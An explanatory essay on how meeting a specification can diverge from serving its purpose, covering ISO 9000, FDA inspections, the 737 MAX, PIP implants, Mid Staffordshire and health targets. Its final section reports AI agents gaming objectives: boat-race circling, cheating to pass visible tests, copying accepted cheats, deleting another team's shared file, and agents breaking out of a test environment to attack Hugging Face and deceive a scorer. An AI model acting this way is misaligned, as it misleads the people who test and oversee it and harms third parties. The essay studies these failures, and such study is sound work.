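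The strongest evidence in favour of the standard is financial. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) studied 554 publicly traded manufacturers that gained their first certificate in the 1990s. The main comparison matched each firm with an uncertified one in the same industry that had similar assets and a similar return on assets two years before certification. Three years after certification, the certified firms' return on assets had improved by 3.94 percentage points more than that of the matched firms. This was a large difference, since the certified firms had started at about 15.7%.

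Only 147 firms still had data by then, and the effect ranged from 2.3 points to almost 9, depending on the comparison group. Corbett and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to lower production costs relative to sales. In many cases, the certified firms hardly improved while the uncertified ones declined. The researchers think that preparing for certification contributed, but that other management changes probably did too. They suggest that some firms have a "gene for good management" which ISO 9000 switches on. If so, a badly managed firm would gain much less from the same certificate.

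Certification can also benefit manufacturers because customers trust it. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, found that American manufacturing facilities grew faster after certification, and that operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more difficulty learning about suppliers. Economists would expect this pattern if the certificate works as a signal that helps buyers choose among suppliers whose quality they can't observe.

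The two results are compatible, since one concerns profit and the other growth. A certificate may have helped some firms cut waste and others find customers. Both could happen without the product suiting its users better, because a firm can earn more by making an unhelpful product more cheaply or by selling it to more people.

### How much an inspector's visit can predict

Recalls are closer to what users experience than profits are. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, followed medical device plants over seven years and found that, overall, inspection results predicted later recalls. The study's *Online Appendices A and B* count 4,767 inspections, including 1,570 by investigators who had already inspected the same site.

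This is good evidence for auditing procedures. A plant that keeps sloppy records may well make sloppy devices. By then, the rules also covered design, so an investigator could notice a missing validation study as well as a badly maintained machine. An inspection can therefore give useful warning of problems, even though it doesn't directly test whether a device suits its patients.

In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), George Ball explains that an investigator's findings are highly predictive on a first visit to a plant but "not nearly as predictive" when the same investigator returns. He suspects complacency. According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA*, the study also found that a plant's recall hazard, the rate at which recalls occur, rose by 21% at a second inspection by the same investigator and by 57% after a third.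 Outsourcing-Pharma reports that the increase appeared regardless of the result the investigator gave.

The researchers recommended rotating investigators, which would be inexpensive. The numbers alone don't prove that familiarity caused the extra recalls, because FDA didn't assign investigators at random and might have sent the same person back to plants that already worried it. But that wouldn't easily explain why the findings also became less informative. Audits of the same factory against the same criteria evidently became less useful once the auditor knew the place.

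### An aircraft that followed its specification and an implant that didn't

The well-known failures of the Boeing 737 MAX and PIP breast implants were of different kinds, and only the 737 MAX shows a gap between specification and purpose. Both are often taken as evidence that certification doesn't work, because regulators had certified the aircraft as airworthy and an approved body had certified the quality system behind the implants.

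Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading.

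Boeing accepted the single sensor because it assumed that a crew would quickly recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it with the normal controls, or switch off the motor causing it. Boeing therefore classed an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and requires less protection against a single failure.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended activations in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause them. A false sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots on the two flights had to interpret several simultaneous alarms instead of the single problem Boeing's test pilots had faced. The guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a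 committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

Boeing's false assumption about pilots was part of what Zave and Jackson call *K*, the domain knowledge, so MCAS could meet its specification and still crash the aircraft. Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. An auditor who compared Boeing's safety assessment with those guidelines would have found no discrepancy, because both contained the same mistake.

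Some parts of the aircraft did fail to conform to specification. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Indonesian aircraft, and on most MAX aircraft the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work. But sensors sometimes fail in service, and an airliner has to survive when they do. Boeing responded by changing what the software was supposed to do. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-nose event, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column.

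The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) declared that it used a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled many of its breast implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison. A British government review found in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic. The implants were less fit for purpose because they broke their specification, not because the specification was flawed. A laboratory could have caught the substitution by comparing the gel with the declared formula.

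TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had assessed PIP's quality system under European law. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It did not test the implants or examine the business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying. PIP could therefore show the auditor suitable procedures and fill the implants with a different silicone after the auditor left.

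Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an auditor in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply with the law, the auditor had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the auditor's involvement was meant to protect the patients who would receive the devices, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

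German courts rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, after years of conflicting decisions, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The European ruling showed that the audit's legal purpose was to protect patients, yet the law did not routinely require the auditor to examine the implants. An auditor that never looked for evidence of problems was also less likely to find evidence that would oblige it to investigate further.

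The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires auditors to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices or of the production process during the visit. That would have given them a much better chance of catching PIP. But a surprise visit to Boeing's factory would not have revealed the flaw in MCAS, because the system was installed as designed.

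## What happened when services were judged by standards and targets?

Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1985), in *A Conceptual Model of Service Quality and Its Implications for Future Research*, explain why knowledge about the quality of goods is not enough for services. Most services are performances rather than objects, so a firm can rarely specify them precisely or inspect them before the sale. Nobody can test a night's nursing in advance the way a laboratory can test a breast implant. Services also vary between employees, between customers and from day to day. The customer helps to produce the result too. A barber depends on the customer's description of the haircut and a doctor on the patient's account of the symptoms, so a competent provider can do badly because the customer left something out.

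Many of the qualities that matter in a service also become apparent only when people use it. A shopper can see the colour of a shirt before buying it, but learns how reliable or courteous a firm is only by dealing with it. Some qualities are hard to judge even afterwards. Few people who have had their appendix out can tell whether they needed the operation or whether the surgeon did it well.

### The gaps model

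Parasuraman and colleagues interviewed 14 executives at four American firms, in banking, credit cards, stockbroking and appliance repair, and ran 12 focus groups with consumers. They concluded that customers judge a service by the gap between what they expected and what they think they received. One woman rated a repairman excellent because he fixed her appliance and explained how to fix it herself next time. A man was frustrated with his bank for refusing to cash a payroll cheque postdated by one day. The law may have required this, but nobody at the bank told him so.

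In the model, this gap results from four others on the firm's side. One is that managers may misunderstand what customers expect. Privacy came up in every focus group on banking and stockbroking, but executives rarely mentioned it. Most executives also thought a large firm would signal strength, while repair customers associated quality with small independent firms.

Managers may understand what customers expect and still fail to turn it into a standard. The repair firm's executives knew that customers wanted a quick response, but found it hard to specify one because demand for air conditioner and lawnmower repairs peaks in summer, when staff want to go on holiday.

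Employees may not meet a standard even when one exists. All four firms had standards, such as answering 90% of calls within ten seconds or keeping errors in statements below 1%, but had trouble sticking to them because employees' performance varied.

The last gap is between what a firm delivers and what it tells customers. A firm can promise too much in its advertising, or fail to mention what it does well. The stockbroker banned its employees from trading on their own behalf for 48 hours after the firm supplied information, but didn't tell customers about the ban. People in the focus groups suspected that brokers kept the good deals for themselves.

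A conformance audit examines only the gap between the standard and the service delivered, so a firm could close that gap completely and still disappoint every caller. An auditor can use a telephone log to work out how often staff met the ten-second rule. The log can't show whether customers would rather wait a minute for somebody who can solve their problem, or whether managers forgot to include privacy in the standards.

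The model is a theory built from interviews. In its equation, GAP5 = *f*(GAP1, GAP2, GAP3, GAP4), the customer's gap depends on the firm's four gaps, but the form of that dependence is not specified. *A Review of Literature on the Gaps Model on Service Quality* collects almost 30 years of criticism of the model's concepts and methods, and finds that marketing researchers still used it and its questionnaire more than any other instrument for studying service quality. Its main weakness for assurance is that it defines quality by what customers perceive. Customers with low expectations will be satisfied with poor service, and a patient may be delighted with an unnecessary operation. To assess whether a hospital is fit for purpose, an assessor has to ask patients for their views and also find out what happened to them.

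### Mid Staffordshire

Patients at Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, received very poor emergency care for several years while the organisation that ran it, the Mid Staffordshire trust, reported meeting nearly all the national standards. The main evidence about the care comes from a report by the regulator, the Healthcare Commission, titled *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009). The later Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by the barrister Robert Francis, examined why the regulator and other supervisors had not acted sooner.

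The Mid Staffordshire trust held three stars, the highest rating, in 2003, despite a highly critical inspection report the year before. In 2004 it dropped to no stars, apparently in large part because it had failed to submit the required data. The Commission then replaced the stars with an "annual health check", in which every trust declared whether it complied with a list of core standards. The Commission rated Mid Staffordshire "fair" for both quality and use of resources in 2005/06. In April 2007 the trust declared that it had reasonable assurance of meeting 41 of the 44 standards.

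The Commission checked these declarations against its own data. It then aimed to visit the tenth of trusts that seemed most likely to have overstated their compliance, and another tenth chosen at random. A visit normally covered five standards and could consist entirely of reviewing paperwork. Robert Cleary, who had run the assessments, told the inquiry that inspectors checking a training standard would look for a course programme and a list of attendees. They would ask how managers knew the training was acceptable, but would not ask the nurses who had taken it.

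The trust's record on hygiene shows how one document can support another. In January 2007 two Commission staff visited to check its compliance with a new hygiene code. They read documents and questioned managers, but did not inspect the premises. The Commission's witnesses later described the visit as a trial of its methods rather than a formal inspection. A colleague nevertheless wrote to the trust that she was "reassured and indeed impressed", and the trust quoted her letter in its declaration as evidence of compliance. The apparently positive inspection also reassured a local council committee that had been worried about cleanliness. Meanwhile, members of a patients' forum had been visiting the wards unannounced, and reported that the emergency assessment unit fell below the appropriate standards "all too frequently".

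The Healthcare Commission eventually found deficiencies at virtually every stage of emergency care. The emergency department had so few nurses that receptionists with no clinical training assessed patients as they arrived. In the assessment unit, nobody had trained the nurses to read the heart monitors. The hospital ran a single emergency operating list at weekends, so somebody who broke a hip on a Friday might wait until Monday or Tuesday for surgery and go without food and drink for many hours on each of those days. Relatives described unanswered call bells and patients lying in wet or soiled sheets, sometimes for hours.

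Of the 103 patients and relatives who contacted the investigators, 99 were critical or had had a poor experience. People with a grievance are more likely to come forward, but the trust was also in the worst 20% on 39 of 62 questions in the 2007 national inpatient survey, which didn't depend on patients making contact themselves. The table compares the official record with this and other evidence from the two reports.

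| Subject | Official record | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standards of care | 9 out of 9 | From 2005/06 to 2007/08, deaths of adult emergency patients were 27% to 45% above the expected number |
| Privacy and dignity | A high mark, because the trust had a policy and somebody responsible for it | Worst 20% in England for treating patients with respect and dignity |
| Hygiene | Compliant | Far more patients than expected reported dirty wards and staff who did not wash their hands |
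| Learning from incidents | Compliant | The trust failed to report some serious incidents and missed chances to learn from them |

The death rates need careful interpretation because the expected number of deaths was adjusted for patients' age, sex and condition, among other things, using the trust's records, which were poor. A high rate also can't show which patients would have lived with better care. But the Commission put the probability that chance explained the excess at less than 5%, and it found plenty of bad care, through interviews and case notes, that could have contributed.

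The Commission already held some of this evidence when it assessed the 2007 declaration. Its database flagged 77 items on which the trust looked worse than expected or had attracted a negative comment. These included much worse than expected hospital death rates for five groups of conditions, but also a failure to publish race equality statistics on the trust's website. Another 903 items looked normal and 61 looked good. Inspectors examined the trust in July 2007, partly because of doubts that it could have improved as fast as it claimed, but they found no non-compliance. Heather Wood, who led the later investigation, concluded that the trust had been in "chaos" at the time.

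Analysts in a separate programme that looked for unusual death rates finally exposed the problem. They raised 11 alerts about the trust, four of them after the investigation had started. The trust blamed the way it recorded clinical data but couldn't support that explanation. Local people were also complaining about the care.

Other warning signs never reached the people who needed them. The trust's board seemed largely unaware of complaints about unfed patients and soiled beds, because these were listed in its reports under headings such as "communication" and "quality of care". In a 2006 survey, only 27% of the trust's staff said they would be happy to be treated there, compared with 42% nationally.

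The inquiry found that the inspections seemed to concentrate on systems rather than on the care patients received. It also criticised the regional health authority for putting targets before patients, and for trying to rebut the death rates instead of considering that care might be poor. In his covering letter, Francis wrote that the causes included standards and ways of measuring compliance that did not focus on a service's effect on patients. He recommended fundamental standards that no hospital should be allowed to breach.

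The standards weren't the only problem, because some of the trust's declarations look doubtful even when judged against them. In March 2007 the board changed its answer on keeping clinicians' skills up to date from non-compliant to compliant, and its minutes recorded no clear reason. Anna Walker, the Commission's former chief executive, said that the health service knew perfectly well what the standards were for, and that she struggled to understand how the board had judged itself compliant. A more thorough check of conformance might have caught such answers. Even the Commission's limited inspections found some errors: in 2006/07, it qualified the declarations of 17 trusts after 85 visits.

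But stricter checking would not have supplied missing standards. Wood pointed out that the standards often did not cover whether clinical staffing was adequate. In 2006/07 the trust set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, and lost more than 150 posts, including many nursing posts, although it already had comparatively few staff. That decision probably affected patients more than most of what the trust had to declare.

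The paperwork could also make an organisation look worse than it was. The organisation that bought care for the same part of Staffordshire was rated "weak" in 2007, partly because it couldn't produce the documents for a different hospital, even though Commission staff had seen for themselves that the hospital had been rebuilt to meet the standard.

### Goodhart's law and English health targets

Mid Staffordshire also had to meet a national target of seeing all emergency patients and moving them out of the department within four hours. The regional health authority noted in 2007 that the trust had met the target. The Healthcare Commission later found that the trust had moved doctors from seriously ill patients to people with minor ailments to avoid breaching the limit. Staff also transferred patients to another unit to "stop the clock", where nobody was assigned to monitor them.

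The economist Charles Goodhart had described the general problem in his work on British monetary policy. Goodhart's law holds that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Short waits in the emergency department may be a good sign of a well-run hospital as long as nobody is rewarded for them. Once managers' jobs depend on waiting times, they will look for the easiest way to reduce them, which may not involve running the hospital better.

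From 2001 to 2005, the government published an annual rating for every trust in the English health service, from zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose trusts did badly risked dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet economic planning.

They divide an organisation's performance into a priority domain and everything else. Parts of the priority domain have good measures, parts have only imperfect ones, and parts have no usable data. Governing by targets therefore means assuming that it does no harm to leave out both the non-priority performance and the priorities without data, and that the available measures are good enough for the rest. It also means assuming that there will be little gaming, which they define as subverting the target, for example by meeting it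 in a way that defeats its purpose.

Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that are dials, which can be read directly, and tin openers, which only show where to investigate. Mid Staffordshire's death rate was a tin opener, because it could not measure the quality of care by itself but was a good reason to look at the wards. The trust spent much of its effort disputing the number.

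Soviet factories had shown several ways to game a target. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible director produced 105% of the plan but never 125%. A single threshold for everyone gave those performing above it a reason to slip back towards it. Managers neglected whatever the plan didn't count, which was often quality. In England, many family doctors' practices tried to meet a target to see patients within 48 hours by refusing to book appointments any further ahead, contrary to its purpose. A voter raised the target with Tony Blair, the prime minister, during the 2005 election campaign.

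When a trust reports that it has met its targets, the government can't tell whether all is well or whether the trust has neglected what nobody measures, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or manipulated the data. All three problems occurred in English hospitals and ambulance services. Bristol Eye Hospital met its targets for new patients partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and a consultant there estimated that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight as a result. Inspectors reported in 2003 that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under an eight-minute target.

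### Targets that helped

NHS waiting times fell under the targets. Bevan and Hood reported improvement on the key targets in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), but also signs that some trusts had manipulated their data. Nicholas Timmins, a health policy writer quoted by LSE, had no doubt that "targets and terror" had worked, because the approach made managers concentrate on waiting times.

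To test whether the targets caused the fall in England, economists could compare it with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not rate its hospitals in this way. In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Propper and colleagues examined the share of people on waiting lists who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months for planned treatment. Long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the difference depended on which data they used. In a 2010 paper, Propper and colleagues found no sign that English hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored work or sent patients home in worse health.

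In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) tested whether the four-hour emergency target had caused the same kinds of harm, with hospitals neglecting other work or making their waits look shorter than they were. Waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of the distortions critics had predicted.

The statistical studies are better evidence about the effect of targets across England than one hospital's experience. They don't contradict what investigators saw at Stafford, because a national average can improve while a few hospitals behave badly. The studies also had to rely on data that hospitals recorded, so they could detect a rise in deaths but would probably have missed unanswered call bells.

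The successful targets seem to differ from the others first in that they measured something patients wanted for its own sake. Somebody in pain who needs a new hip wants a shorter wait, so a hospital that really shortens it has met a need. A dignity policy, by contrast, is at best a means to dignity. Waiting times are also fairly easy to check, since patients know how long they waited and can contradict a false record. That makes gaming harder, though Mid Staffordshire still gamed a target of this kind.

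Spare capacity probably mattered too. Health spending was rising fast across the UK in the early 2000s, and a hospital with money could meet a target by hiring staff. Mid Staffordshire was cutting nurses and closed more than 100 beds between 2005 and 2008, so it could often speed up one patient's care only by taking a doctor away from another. Money may help explain why most English hospitals could shorten waits without obviously damaging their other work, but it can't explain why England improved more than Scotland, where spending also rose.

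Even a well-chosen target doesn't measure problems outside its scope. At Mid Staffordshire, the figure for four-hour waits in A&E looked fine even though the death rates looked worrying, so patients depended on somebody following up the death rates.

### Why organisations drift towards documents

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, where auditors could not watch most of the work and often lacked the expertise to judge it. They therefore audited the organisation's own systems of control. This encouraged organisations to create systems that produced evidence for auditors, whether or not those systems improved the work. Power called the result "rituals of verification". He also argued that when an audited organisation failed, people usually demanded more auditing instead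 of asking what audits could detect.

Wood's evidence to the inquiry fits this account closely. A trust could show that it had a risk committee whose minutes went to another committee and eventually to the board, where often nobody really considered them. The assessors might then have had to accept that the system existed. The Commission had practical reasons for working this way. It had to cover every trust each year with limited staff, the government wanted "light touch" regulation, and Cleary said there were few usable measures of outcomes. Inspectors could also read minutes in the same way at every trust.

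Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, explain how the drift can happen without any pretence. Sociologists had long studied organisations that adopt a policy for show and then ignore it, as PIP did when it declared one silicone and used another. Bromley and Powell call this a decoupling of policy from practice. In a decoupling of means from ends, by contrast, people carry out the policy faithfully but it has little to do with the goal. A hospital might write a dignity policy, appoint somebody to oversee it and review it every year, while nurses on an understaffed ward have no time to help patients to the toilet.

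They argue that the second kind is becoming more common because outsiders increasingly demand transparency and proof that organisations do what they promise. Ignoring a policy is then harder to hide, so organisations put more effort into implementing their policies, even where the effects are hard to measure. Their paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't establish how widespread the problem is. If they are right, stricter audits would fix the first kind of decoupling but could worsen the second by taking staff away from patients to document compliance. The ISO 9000 studies are compatible with this, since they found stronger evidence that procedures improved than that products did.

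Trusts disagreed that the annual health check was a distraction. In a survey of 220 of them about its second year, 93% thought it had a positive effect on patient care, although they were judging a system that let them assess themselves. Wood accepted the individual standards and thought trusts should do things like manage their waste properly, but she objected to the Commission calling the combined result "quality of care". She suggested "organisational arrangements" as a more accurate name.

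## How does the gap between specification and intent arise in AI?

AI developers train a system by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure. If the system can score well without doing what the developer intended, training may lead it to do so. Developers therefore automate, usually without meaning to, the kind of search that hospital managers had to do themselves when they wanted to meet a target without improving care.

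### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini distinguished three kinds of specification in a 2018 post on DeepMind's safety research blog. The ideal specification is what people want the system to do, which they may be unable to put into words. The design specification is what developers write down or reward. The revealed specification is the rule an observer would infer from what the system does.

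*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws the same distinction, using language models as an example. Developers want a model that responds sensibly to any prompt. They train it to predict the next word in a text, which is a powerful but imperfect proxy for that goal.

Verification compares the revealed specification with the design specification, and validation compares the design specification with the ideal one. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer support requests. The company wants its customers' problems solved, but it rewards the agent for closing tickets. The agent closes 950 of 1,000 tickets, but 120 of those 950 customers still have their problem. The measured success rate is 95%. If the problems in the 50 open tickets are also unsolved, the real rate is (950 − 120)/1,000, or 83%.

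An auditor can verify the 95% from the ticket log, but has to ask people whether their problem has gone away to find the other 120 customers. That would be easy here, because about one in eight closed tickets involves an unsolved problem, so a random sample of 100 would probably include about a dozen. It would be much harder if the agent gave medical advice, since patients often can't tell whether the advice was good.

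Training can also make the real rate worse while the measured rate improves. If an earlier version of the agent closed only 900 tickets, 40 of them with the problem unsolved, it helped 860 customers, 30 more than the later version. A company that rewards closed tickets would still train the agent toward the later version.

A call centre could get the same result by paying human staff for closed tickets. Alexander (2018) made this point about Ortega and Maini's distinction in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. The discrepancy also occurs outside machine learning, and even outside software; machine learning just provides new ways to produce it.

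### Three design specifications for one system

One new way the gap arises is that an AI system usually has several design specifications, which may not agree. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. Finally, the company tests the result and decides whether to release it.

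The support agent might have the following three specifications.

| Specification | In the support example | What the company uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | One point for each closed ticket | Adjusting the agent |
| Behaviour specification | "Do not close a ticket until the customer agrees" | Stating how the agent should act |
| Tests | 200 sample conversations, marked for accuracy and politeness | Deciding whether to release it |

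An agent could earn points by closing tickets early, which breaks the written rule, and still get full marks in the tests because the sample conversations end before anyone closes the ticket. An assessor who reports that this agent "meets its specification" needs to say whether the specification is the points system, the written rule or the tests.

Another difference from Shewhart's factory is that an AI system changes in response to its training signal, whereas his relays did not change in response to the inspector's gauge. A high score on that signal is therefore weak evidence that the system is good. The tests give better evidence as long as they stay separate from training. But a company that tries twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best test score is optimising against the tests too, which is an example of Goodhart's law within the production process.

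Even a correct training signal doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but the goal its developers wanted does not. For example, the company might reward its agent only when a customer confirms that the problem is solved. If nearly all the training cases involved customers who wanted refunds, the agent may have learned to give refunds. It would then skilfully arrange a refund for a customer who had only forgotten a password. Verification would not reveal this fault if the test cases were like those in training.

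### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat, and to a student copying someone else's homework to get a good mark.

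*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a well-known case from a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned, expecting it to race. The system learned to score highly by spinning in circles around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the course.

Training produces this behaviour without any intention to cheat. Early in training, a system like this acts more or less at random. When it hits a target, it earns points, and the algorithm makes the moves that led there more likely. If circling earns points faster than racing, circling gradually takes over. The algorithm receives only the points, not what the designers wanted them to represent. A system can game its objective only if some behaviour scores better than the intended one and the search is thorough enough to find it. A flaw in an objective may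 therefore do no harm until developers train a more capable system on it.

Agents built on language models can also game an objective that they only read about in their instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming, here meant cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work.

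Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection reduced the rate, but 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. A reviewer who rejects an agent's cheat may leave it where other agents can copy it, whereas a factory inspector can scrap a bad part without affecting the next one.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

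| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the failures. An agent that had to free up space in a cache shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This freed the space but was not what anybody wanted. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, so its measure is somewhat broader than Krakovna and colleagues' definition.

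The differences near the top of the table may be due to chance. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 4% and 60%. Developers evidently have a lot of influence over how often their models game a task. The figures apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and don't measure how often the same agents cheat in ordinary work.

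Counting cheating also requires recognising it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read everything an agent did in a test and label any step that broke the rules. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants known loopholes in coding tasks, so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for these loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

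An AI system that games a test can cause damage outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

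### Why objectives are incomplete

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argue that more careful drafting usually would not have prevented cases like these. They compare a developer writing a reward function to an employer hiring a worker. In theory, the employer could write a complete contingent contract, which would state the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world and so align the worker's incentives perfectly with the employer's aims. Economists and lawyers have known for decades that employers cannot routinely write such contracts.

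Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons, and most of them apply to the company with the support agent:

- It may not have thought of everything, such as customers who give up and stop replying.
- It may have thought of those customers and decided that covering them wasn't worth the engineering effort.
- It may have no usable signal for "the problem is solved", just as a court can't enforce a contract term that nobody can verify.
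- It may have planned to start with a rough reward and improve it once it had seen the agent at work.

Only the first two look like carelessness, and even the second may be a sensible way to save money. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible pair of input and output, and there are far too many pairs to do this. For a single prompt, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies of 100 fragments.

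People can work with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, yet neither side would expect delivery after a storm had destroyed the crop, or payment for peas that had gone bad. They therefore recommend building AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. Similarly, ISO 9000 counts "generally implied" needs as requirements.

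Language models have made this remedy more realistic than it was in 2018, because they learn from human text and can usually explain the unstated terms of a contract for peas. But a model that can explain those terms may still act against them if its training rewarded something else. The agent that deleted the shared file probably had enough information to infer that the other team would want to keep it.

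The argument shows that some gap between objective and intent will nearly always remain, but not how large the gap is or how often it matters. Of two models with incomplete objectives, one can cheat in 0.8% of runs and the other in 62.8%. An assessor can't reasonably ask a developer for a complete specification, but can ask what the developer did about situations the specification doesn't cover.

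### Testing models against behaviour specifications

Developers have responded to incomplete rewards partly by writing behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents use ordinary language and state broad principles as well as specific rules, so a model can apply them to situations the developers didn't foresee. Developers also use them in training, often by having another model rate answers against the text. Because the documents are public, outsiders can check whether models follow them.

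Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic audit of this kind. They set a modest standard, which they call three-way consistency. A developer's model should satisfy the developer's own specification when the same model acts as the judge. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They split each specification into separate statements, such as one telling the model to be rationally optimistic.
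2. GPT-4.1 invented situations that would test each statement, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and turned them into 20 prompts.
3. The model under test answered each prompt.
4. A judge model read the statement, along with examples of good and bad answers, and decided whether the answer complied.

| Developer | Statements | Prompts | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
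| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

These scores don't show how often the models broke their rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers. The ranking is also weak evidence about the companies, because each company's models were judged against a different document, and a developer could raise its score by writing rules that are easier to follow. Google's rules came from a 2022 research paper about an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, so the company may never have trained the Gemini models in the study to follow them. Using a developer's own model as judge might have hidden some failures, but the scores changed little when the researchers averaged over judges from three companies.

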